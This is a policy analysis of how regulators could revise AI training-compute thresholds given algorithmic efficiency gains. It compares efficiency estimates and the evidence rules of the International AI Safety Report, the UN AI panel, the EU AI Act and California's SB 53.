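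A review body would have to choose between these rates before looking at any numbers. The frontier rate is relevant if the threshold is meant to catch the first model with some dangerous capability. If the aim is to stop others from reproducing that capability with less compute, the body needs the catch-up rate, which is probably much higher. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 includes estimates of both.

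The way researchers count compute widens the gap. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", and analysts normally count only the student's training. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's compute. That appears to be a gain of more than 30 times, but only because the count excludes the teacher's training. Developers may also have trained newer models specifically for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more computation when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

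Other methodological choices lower the estimated efficiency multiplier. Gundlach found a multiplier of only about 1.6 when training data and model size were held fixed, which excludes any gain from better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a multiplier of 6 from its main method and about 10 and 20 from two others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites only the estimate of 6.

The multiplier also depends on which older method a researcher uses as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes a series of increasingly large "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Both results are correct, so if a review body published a multiplier without naming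 the baseline, nobody could check it.

### Two years from 10^25 FLOP

The table applies the adjustment rule to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, using some of these estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Multiplier | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pre-training gains over an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
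| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training compute, by expert judgement | 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model at a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 60 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The thresholds for multipliers of 3 and 60 differ by a factor of 400. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 3,400 A100 chips for a month to reach the higher threshold and about nine to reach the lower one. The higher threshold would still apply mainly to companies with large budgets, but the lower one would also cover university departments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took no more than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. The lower threshold, 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, would therefore be close to the compute used in ordinary research experiments.

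The lowest threshold is probably too low, even if 60 fairly describes recent catch-up. The rule assumes that a gain measured on large models also applies to small ones, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt it. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold in total. Epoch AI's 2024 study also found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones. Each time the threshold falls, the multiplier behind it should be measured again at the new level.

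Frequent reviews would limit the damage from a wrong choice. After six months, multipliers of 3 and 60 give thresholds of 5.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^24, which are only 4.5 times apart. A body could start cautiously and adjust as new models appeared, provided developers disclosed enough for anyone to estimate the models' compute.

### Whether secrecy hides faster progress

Public estimates of efficiency may well be too low. The companies with the best methods publish the least about them, and efficiency studies often exclude their models because compute figures are unavailable. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 for this reason. No study fully captures the gains from post-training, which account for much of the recent improvement. Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers of smaller models get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

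That last number is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks. The developer with the largest advantage is Microsoft, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. Its Phi models rely heavily on synthetic data, and for one of them, phi-4, the much larger GPT-4o helped to write the training material. Part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency is probably GPT-4o's uncounted compute. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to the sheer amount of compute, which leaves limited room for secret methods. (They too depend on outside estimates there, since their top model is OpenAI's undisclosed GPT-4.5.)

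Secrets also leak when engineers change employers, and a rival that learns which ideas worked can skip much of the experimentation that consumed most of OpenAI's research compute. DeepSeek came close to o1's performance within months, apparently with less training compute, and then released its model's weights (the trained parameters). Outsiders can count these parameters, which gives them one of the two numbers they need to calculate the model's training compute.

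A company can publish its model weights and still keep its records private. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. Public evidence also takes time to catch up with the frontier. If it is six months behind and efficiency is actually improving tenfold a year, a threshold based on it will be about three times too high.

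It is unclear whether the missing models bias the estimates up or down. Scher thinks that including o1 would have made one of his trend lines less steep, because o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, which would have made later models look like less of an advance. His critic expects the true multiplier to be higher, in general, than the public one. They agree about most of what they can observe. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed for one score, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13-fold but insisted that real algorithmic progress would be slower than that.

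On this evidence, secrecy might make the public multiplier wrong by a factor of a few. But it is unlikely to explain most of the twentyfold difference between 3 and 60, which comes more from noisy data and the choice of what to measure.

### What private data would and would not settle

Developers' records would settle the factual questions fairly quickly. For an undisclosed run, the company's own figure would replace an estimate that may be too high or too low by a factor of 31. The records would also show which models learned from a larger teacher model and how much compute went to post-training. The most valuable records would be comparisons of old and new methods in large runs, which the public record lacks. Developers' records might also show how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research, which Scher (2026) says is "not publicly established".

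Even with access to company logs, a review body would have to decide whether to use the frontier rate or the catch-up rate, and which older method to take as the baseline. The logs would also lack results from experiments that nobody ran. Ideally, a researcher would measure how much better today's methods are at full scale by training a model of today's size with the methods of 2023, but no company has a commercial reason to pay for that.

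One company's records might also mislead. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer differ widely in efficiency, even after allowing for release dates. Models at the 90th percentile get 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. A developer that shared the log of a single training run could therefore give very different impressions of its progress, depending on which run it chose, without falsifying any figures. A reviewer would need records from many runs, including disappointing ones, and from more than one company.

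Somebody would also have to check developers' figures. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute rules adopted so far rely on developers' own reports, which no government has an independent technical means of verifying. Cloud providers' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so a reviewer could compare them with a developer's log. But a company that trains in its own data centres has no such outside record.

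## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are the closest existing counterparts to a threshold review body. Both summarise the evidence on AI for governments, but neither sets thresholds. They work mainly from published material and depend on companies that keep much of the evidence private.

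### Source rules of the Safety Report

The Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report includes.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives six criteria for a high-quality source. The source should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith, explain its choice of methods, make its limitations clear and have influenced other scientists. The report does not require peer review, because the field moves too fast for it.

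These criteria concern the quality of an argument, whereas the IPCC's rules exclude blogs regardless of quality. Scher's forum post on catch-up progress would probably meet the first five. The sixth works poorly in a fast-moving field because a new result has had no time to influence anyone. More importantly, none of the six requires the data to be open to inspection, so a developer could publish a careful paper about its own training runs, keep the logs private and still qualify.

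The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on evidence "published before December 2025". Its sources include many preprints and company documents, such as the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An asterisk in the reference list marks any paper that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The IPCC rejected a similar flag for grey literature. Of the first 90 references, 41 have an asterisk, although many of these are cited only to identify products in a table of examples.

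The marking looks incomplete, because neither Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer nor OpenAI's well-known 2022 paper on training models with human feedback has an asterisk. Both passed peer review at a conference, so perhaps the team marks only papers that did not. An asterisk shows who wrote a source, but not whether the company withheld the data behind it.

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found that the interim report relied solely on published sources, "with no mechanism to incorporate classified or proprietary data". They explained that this was hard to fix because scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed work, while the most current information belongs to the companies. The paper came from a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Oxford's Martin School.

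### What developers keep to themselves

The 2026 edition treats the knowledge gap between developers and outsiders as one of four main obstacles to managing AI risks. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and protecting intellectual property, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed material.

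Outsiders cannot easily make up for this by repeating the work. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and since 2020 the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year. On that trend, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than any they have released, so a reviewer who studies only public models will underestimate frontier capabilities.

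The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists, as one of the questions that still need research, how policymakers can best obtain safety-relevant information. It also notes that biological and chemical risks are difficult to assess fully because much of the relevant research is classified. This secrecy is separate from commercial confidentiality, and a company's consent would not remove it.

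Developers can bring private knowledge into the Safety Report by reviewing drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 draft. A reviewer at one of them might know from internal records that an estimate was wrong and object to it without giving a source. The writers could then drop the estimate without readers learning why. There is no evidence that this happened, but the IPCC publishes its review comments, and the 2026 edition's account of its review process does not mention doing so. A threshold review body that let companies comment on a draft multiplier would need to publish their comments.

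### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, created the UN panel on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their main task is an annual report "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel can also issue shorter briefs on particular themes.

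Neither the resolution nor the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel contains a rule on confidential submissions. The resolution allows members to "consult informally with external experts", so an engineer could describe a training run to them in conversation. Neither document specifies whether members may use evidence of that kind, which IPCC authors are not allowed to use.

This is partly because governments left the panel's procedures open. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague resolution. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, each have an assembly of member states that decides such rules. The UN panel may therefore have room to write its own rule on confidential evidence. However, the phrase "existing research" would be an obstacle, because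 a company's training log is a record rather than research.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months and launched it on 1 July. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

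The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". It concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and cites the 2026 Safety Report in support. The two assessments should not be counted as separate evidence for this warning, because Bengio leads both and at least three other members of the UN panel advised on the Safety Report.

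The report also names seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI's productivity gains add up across a whole economy
- effects on jobs
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- energy, water and other resources
- the global supply chain
- whether governance measures work in practice
- effects on individuals and communities

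Algorithmic efficiency is not on the list. The list gives only examples, so the omission does not necessarily mean that the panel considers the question settled or unimportant. But a government that wanted an estimate of the multiplier would probably have to ask for one, and the panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states.

The resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so the preliminary report leaves out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This limit would be awkward for a body reviewing compute thresholds, because the same training run can produce a model for both civilian and military use, and its training compute is the same either way. If a defence laboratory had found a more efficient training method, an estimate of the multiplier that excluded military work would leave it out.

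### Disputes over the panel's independence

Governments disagreed about the panel before it had written anything. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that, at the appointment debate, the UK called trust in the panel's independence essential to its legitimacy, and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The Trump administration complained about "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, according to the Inquirer.

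A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's use of evidence in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They agree with the panel that developers should not assess their own safety, but object that the panel's claims about AI capabilities "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" and that it does not explain how it corrects for this. Dignum had herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

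They could have chosen stronger examples than benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every few months. The panel took most of its benchmark data from Epoch AI, and the doubling estimate seems to come from METR. Neither organisation develops frontier models. But the panel also cites company documents, including Anthropic's technical report on its own Claude Mythos Preview, and unlike the Safety Report, it does not mark them in its reference list. The central complaint is therefore fair, and the panel should explain how much weight it gives to evidence from a company with an interest in the conclusion. A threshold review body could do this by publishing its multiplier twice, once with developers' evidence and once without it.

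Tucker and colleagues also want more openness about funding and members' interests. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the panel has not published their declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing declarations and setting rules on when a member must withdraw from a decision.

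In September 2026 the dispute turned to particular donors, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties do not show that anyone changed a finding to please a donor, and the panel's first report was not flattering to AI companies.

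Such ties would matter more in a body that used confidential evidence. Readers who distrust the UN panel can check its sources themselves. If a threshold review body relied on a secret log, readers would have only the reviewers' word for what it showed, and the reviewers' financial interests would be one of the few things readers could check. Such a body ought to publish its members' declarations of interest.

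One remedy Tucker and colleagues propose is for the panel to publish the evidence people submit to it, along with meeting summaries and its responses to expert feedback. This would make confidential evidence harder to obtain, because developers would be unlikely to hand over training logs on those terms. A workable compromise might be to publish a register of who submitted what kind of document, and which conclusions relied on it, instead of the documents themselves.

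### A trusted intermediary for company data

Pouget and colleagues proposed a different way to use private evidence. Companies would give it to a data custodian, a trusted third party that could "filter, aggregate, and anonymize" the data before publication and would release only agreed results. Fluorocarbon producers once pooled their production figures in a similar way. One workshop participant reported real interest from AI companies, and the paper suggests that government AI safety institutes could act as custodians.

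The proposal is only a sketch, and it was written with other data in mind, such as results of model evaluations, statistics on AI use and observed impacts. Some of these are easy to combine. For example, a custodian can add up the users of five chatbots without asking how each company built its model. Efficiency multipliers can be combined only if the companies measured them against the same older method, at a similar scale and with the same rules for counting compute.

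Aggregation means publishing combined figures so that readers cannot work out any single company's figure. Suppose five developers measured their multipliers in the same way and reported 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20 to a custodian. The table shows what the custodian could publish and how each choice would affect a threshold of 10^25 FLOP after one year.

| Published figure | Multiplier | New threshold | What it reveals |
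|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 1.25 × 10^24 | No company's own figure |
| Median | 5 | 2 × 10^24 | One company's exact figure, without its name |
| Highest | 20 | 5 × 10^23 | The most efficient company's exact figure, without its name |

A review body that wanted to catch the first dangerous model would be most interested in the highest figure, which aggregation is supposed to hide. The mean hides every individual figure, but it would give a threshold two and a half times too high for the most efficient developer. The mean is also easy to distort. If that developer reported 50 instead of 20, the mean would rise from 8 to 14 and the median would not change.

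Anonymising the data would be hard because so few companies train at the frontier. Anyone in the industry could guess the owner of a log that described a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a given month. The custodian could leave out the size and date, but reviewers need the size to judge whether a result applies at the threshold. Filtering out commercially sensitive details could also remove information that reviewers need, such as the choice of baseline and the use of a larger teacher model.

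The custodian would also have to ensure that companies told the truth. Pouget and colleagues recognise that competition and legal worries could affect what companies share, and they mention reporting duties and legal protection for those that disclose. They also note that institutes with regulatory powers, such as the EU's AI Office, may have a different relationship with industry. This creates a dilemma for anyone reviewing a threshold, because companies will probably speak more freely to a custodian that cannot punish them, but only one with legal powers could demand the records of disappointing runs.

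Even so, a custodian could examine the logs, calculate a multiplier by a published method and release the result with an error range and the number of contributors. The Safety Report and the UN panel cannot do this under their present arrangements. Outsiders could criticise the method, but they would have to trust the custodian about the data.

### Two reports, but no threshold

The Carnegie and Oxford paper's main recommendation was two separate assessments. The UN would run a broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments would help write the reports over a cycle of several years. A group of independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single organisation could be fast, rigorous and politically inclusive at once. They wanted the UN and the scientists to cooperate, but warned the UN against relying too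 heavily on the scientists' report, because governments that felt excluded might reject the result.

Two assessments now exist, but they do not divide the work that way. Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel consists of independent experts working on an annual schedule, and the United Nations states that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". This protects the panel from the line-by-line bargaining that worries critics of the IPCC. It also means governments have not committed to anything in either assessment.

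The original division has some appeal for a threshold, because independent scientists could estimate the multiplier while governments decided the threshold's purpose and took responsibility for it. However, the governments' half would be slow enough to cause problems. An IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and a multiplier of 3 a year compounds to 243 in five years. Governments would have to agree on the adjustment rule in advance and let it use the scientists' latest estimates between their own reports.

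An annual estimate might also be too slow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the panel's working groups publish reports every six months, first as public drafts and then in final form. The General Assembly did not require this, but the panel's power to issue briefs would allow something similar. A six-monthly brief on algorithmic efficiency would suit a threshold review body.

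The Safety Report has published a multiplier before. The interim report of 2024 estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving 1.5 to 3 times a year, and projected that by the end of 2026 developers would use compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently than in 2023. Under that projection, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in 2023 should fall to between 5 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. The executive summary of the January 2025 edition still gave growth rates for compute and training data, but on efficiency it said only that algorithms would achieve more with the same computation.

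An assessment can omit a number when the evidence is weak, but a body reviewing a threshold has to choose one, even if it keeps the old threshold. To help it choose, the body could adapt a method from the report's 2026 edition, for which Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities. A similar exercise could ask experts for a multiplier and a range. Some of the experts could examine confidential logs first, and the body could then compare their answers with those of experts who had seen only public evidence.

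Someone would still have to turn the range into a threshold. Under the interim report's range of 1.5 to 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall after one year to 6.7 × 10^24 at the low end of the range or 3.3 × 10^24 at the high end. A government mainly worried about missing a dangerous model would choose the lower threshold, and one that wanted to spare smaller developers would choose the higher. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel could settle that choice, because the report makes no policy recommendations and the panel may not prescribe policy.

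## The European Union and California: laws for revising a threshold

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel can change a compute threshold, but two laws already in force assign that task to public bodies. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, amend the European threshold and demand records from developers. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review its threshold every year but gives the department no power to obtain records. The European threshold has not changed since legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and California's first review is due on 1 January 2027.

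### The European presumption and how to amend it

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI fall on developers of models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These developers must test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

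According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, but they can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. These arguments will give the Commission some private evidence on efficiency, but the sample will be biased, because a company has good reason to show that 2 × 10^25 FLOP produced a mediocre model and no reason to volunteer that 5 × 10^24 produced an excellent one.

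Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The Commission makes the change by delegated act, a procedure by which EU legislators let it amend details of a law. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment, though Article 97 does not require it.

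Erben and colleagues recommend a twice-yearly review, which would strain this procedure. If Parliament extended the objection period to six months, the Commission would be finishing its next review before the previous change took effect. In those six months, a threshold meant to track a fixed capability should fall by a factor of 1.7 if the efficiency multiplier is 3, and by a factor of 3.2 if it is 10.

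The Act is meant to cover the most advanced models, not those above a fixed capability, so its threshold should normally rise. Efficiency still matters, because a developer with unusually good methods may match the leading models with far less compute. Suppose the leading models take 5 × 10^26 FLOP and one developer is 20 times as efficient as its rivals. It could match them with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the present threshold but well below a threshold of 10^26. To set such a threshold, the Commission needs to know how much developers differ in efficiency at a given time, as well as how fast the whole field improves.

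### What the Commission can demand

Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that developers must keep. In Better Regulation's copy of the annexes (2024), this includes "the computational resources used to train the model", with the number of FLOP as an example, along with training time and energy consumption. Developers give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, only when it asks. The separate documentation for their business customers covers matters such as intended uses, technical requirements and training data, and apparently need not include the compute figure.

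The duty applies well below the threshold, because the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The AI Office can therefore ask for compute figures in the range where Epoch AI's public database is least complete. Models under free and open-source licences may be exempt unless they pose systemic risk, but outsiders can at least count their parameters.

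The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, count pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as training compute, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A figure calculated this way should include some computation that public estimates leave out, such as the computation used to generate synthetic training text for Microsoft's Phi models.

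With compute figures and test results for many models, a reviewer could repeat the public studies of efficiency without guessing the compute. The reviewer might not get records of controlled comparisons or failed runs, because Annex XI does not clearly require developers to document them. Article 91 lets the Commission demand additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act, but whether one training method beats another has little to do with compliance, and a developer's lawyers would surely object. Under the same article, the Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and the Commission may do so if the panel needs the information for its own tasks.

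*Article 92* allows the Commission to test a model itself, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, makes clear that the Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The test results would provide an independent measure of capability to compare with the documented compute. But the Commission has limited capacity to run these tests. The unit that conducts evaluations had 36 staff just before these powers took effect in August, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

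Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets. The text of *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The deletion requirement complicates a threshold review, because an IPCC-style check of an alleged error needs the original records. The Commission could argue that it needs those records for as long as the threshold based on them applies, and it would do well to settle this with developers before collecting the data.

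### The scientific panel

The EU already has an expert body that could advise on a threshold. The Commission appointed the 60 members of its scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. The members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and their areas of expertise include compute measurement.

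*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the independence rules for panel members. During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise it, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The regulation sets no waiting period for former employees, so an engineer could leave a developer one month and join the panel the next if they declared the earlier job. The rules are stricter for experts who test models on the Commission's behalf, because the Commission must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

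If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, Article 90 allows it to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The alert must give reasons and needs the votes of a majority of members, which is 31 if all the seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. An alert could bring an unusually efficient model under the stricter rules without any change to the threshold.

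The artificialintelligenceact.eu overview does not explicitly list reviewing the threshold among the panel's tasks. The closest task it lists is advising on which models pose systemic risk. The European Commission probably expects advice on compute thresholds, since it asked for expertise in them in its call for applicants. How the tasks are worded could still matter, because the panel may request a developer's documents only to carry out its tasks.

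The panel has an easier way to gather public evidence. Three members can ask for a hearing with companies, researchers and others, and the Commission must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions.

### One compute figure, from developer to decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as leading models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Because the model is under the threshold, the developer has no automatic duty to notify anyone, so it records the figure in its technical documentation without disclosing it.

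The panel suspects from the model's test scores that the developer has a much better training method. The Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair, can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to study the question. To request the documentation, the rapporteur needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The request must show that the work is impossible without the documents and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs.

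The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves, the Commission may send the developer a formal demand with a deadline and a warning of fines for false or incomplete answers. Before seeing the information, the rapporteur must promise to use it only for the stated purpose and explain how they will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a leak.

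The three experts confirm the figure and conclude that other companies will soon adopt the method. The panel recommends a threshold of 5 × 10^24, and the Commission adopts it by delegated act.

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| AI Office | The documentation, until it no longer needs it |
| Rapporteur and two contributors | The figure, for a limited time |
| The other 57 panel members | The panel's opinion, but not the documentation |
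| EU member states | A report that the panel asked for documents, and the planned change when the Commission consults their experts |
| European Parliament and Council | The adopted act, with at least three months to object |
| Governments outside the EU | The published act, and possibly the figure if their regulators have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
| The public and rival developers | The act, the panel members' declarations of interest, and the panel's opinion unless it would reveal confidential information |

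Most of those voting on the panel's opinion would rely on three colleagues' reading of the documents. Article 97 gives the European Parliament no right to the underlying evidence, so a member might vote on the act without seeing the figure, even if a regulator in Tokyo had seen it. It is also unclear whether the Commission would have to publish an edited opinion if the full one contained a secret.

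Rival developers are worst off, because a company with a model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would face new duties based on a document it could not read. EU law gives companies more access to evidence when the Commission plans to fine them. Under the regulation of July 2026, a company facing a fine can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted file, including other companies' documents, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. These advisers may not pass on what they read, and must tell the Commission if they join the company or a competitor within three years. The Commission can still withhold a document in exceptional cases.

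A threshold review could borrow this arrangement and let affected companies and governments each name an outside expert to examine the log. More people would check the evidence than in the panel's procedure, and far fewer would hold a copy than under the IPCC's rules. The Commission would need a new legal basis, because the present rules exist to protect a company's right to defend itself.

### California's annual review

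SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold. According to National Law Review, a developer is covered as soon as it starts training such a model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

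The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its instructions are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which Public.Law reproduces. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the state's law. It must also take account of input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. (The list does not name civil society groups, but it does not exclude them either.)

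The remaining, practical criteria are that developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, that the test is simple, and that somebody other than the developer can verify the answer. These criteria favour a threshold based on total training compute over one that adjusts the total for the efficiency of each model's methods. An outsider can check a compute total from the number of chips and how long they ran, but would need results from the developer's private experiments to check an efficiency adjustment.

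California's law does not settle what evidence the department may use to choose the threshold. Section 22757.14 refers to "scientific literature" and recent developments, without requiring peer review. It gives the department no power to demand a training log and does not guarantee confidentiality to a company that offers one. Companies will probably submit only what they would be willing to publish, which suits open review but leaves the department dependent on the public record. The same section requires the state's Attorney General, from 2027, to publish combined, anonymous information each year about whistleblower reports from developers' employees, which shows how officials can report on confidential material.

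The department reports to the Legislature, and even a well-supported recommendation would take effect only if the Legislature changed the law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust its scope by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the annual report.

SB 53 also lets companies redact the safety documents they must publish, to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, they must describe the nature of what they removed and keep the unredacted information for five years. A California developer therefore still has the original if a dispute arises later, whereas the Commission must eventually delete its copy. But the public learns only what kind of information was removed, and the annual review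 gives the department no right to see it.

### Where the two reviews stand

In Europe, the main public proposal is to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted this in 2025 to ease the burden on local companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission planned to brief member states that September, and the study by Erben and colleagues, published in October, recommended 10^26 FLOP. (The study is not the Commission's official position.)

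They mainly argue that a 10^25 threshold would capture too many models for regulators to assess, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Public evidence on the number of models is poor, and their projections for August 2025 to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office could narrow this range considerably by requesting compute figures and publishing the total number of models, which would not expose any single company.

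Erben and colleagues also consider linking the threshold directly to the largest known training run, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the run's compute were confidential, the threshold would reveal it. For a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would announce a threshold of 4 × 10^25, and anyone could multiply by ten. To prevent this, the Commission would have to round the threshold heavily or base it on a trend across several companies, which they also suggest.

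Different aims lead to very different thresholds. A threshold that had tracked the capability of a 10^25 FLOP model since the end of 2023, falling by a factor of 3 each year, would be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2026. The proposed 10^26 is 270 times higher. This gap comes mostly from a disagreement about which models the law should cover, so no developer's log could close it.

The European Commission has been slow to choose between the two options it has mentioned, changing the compute threshold and adding further ones. The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although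 experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. In late November 2026, the Commission's published text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. The scientific panel held a special meeting in October on AI models escaping control and on AI that improves itself.

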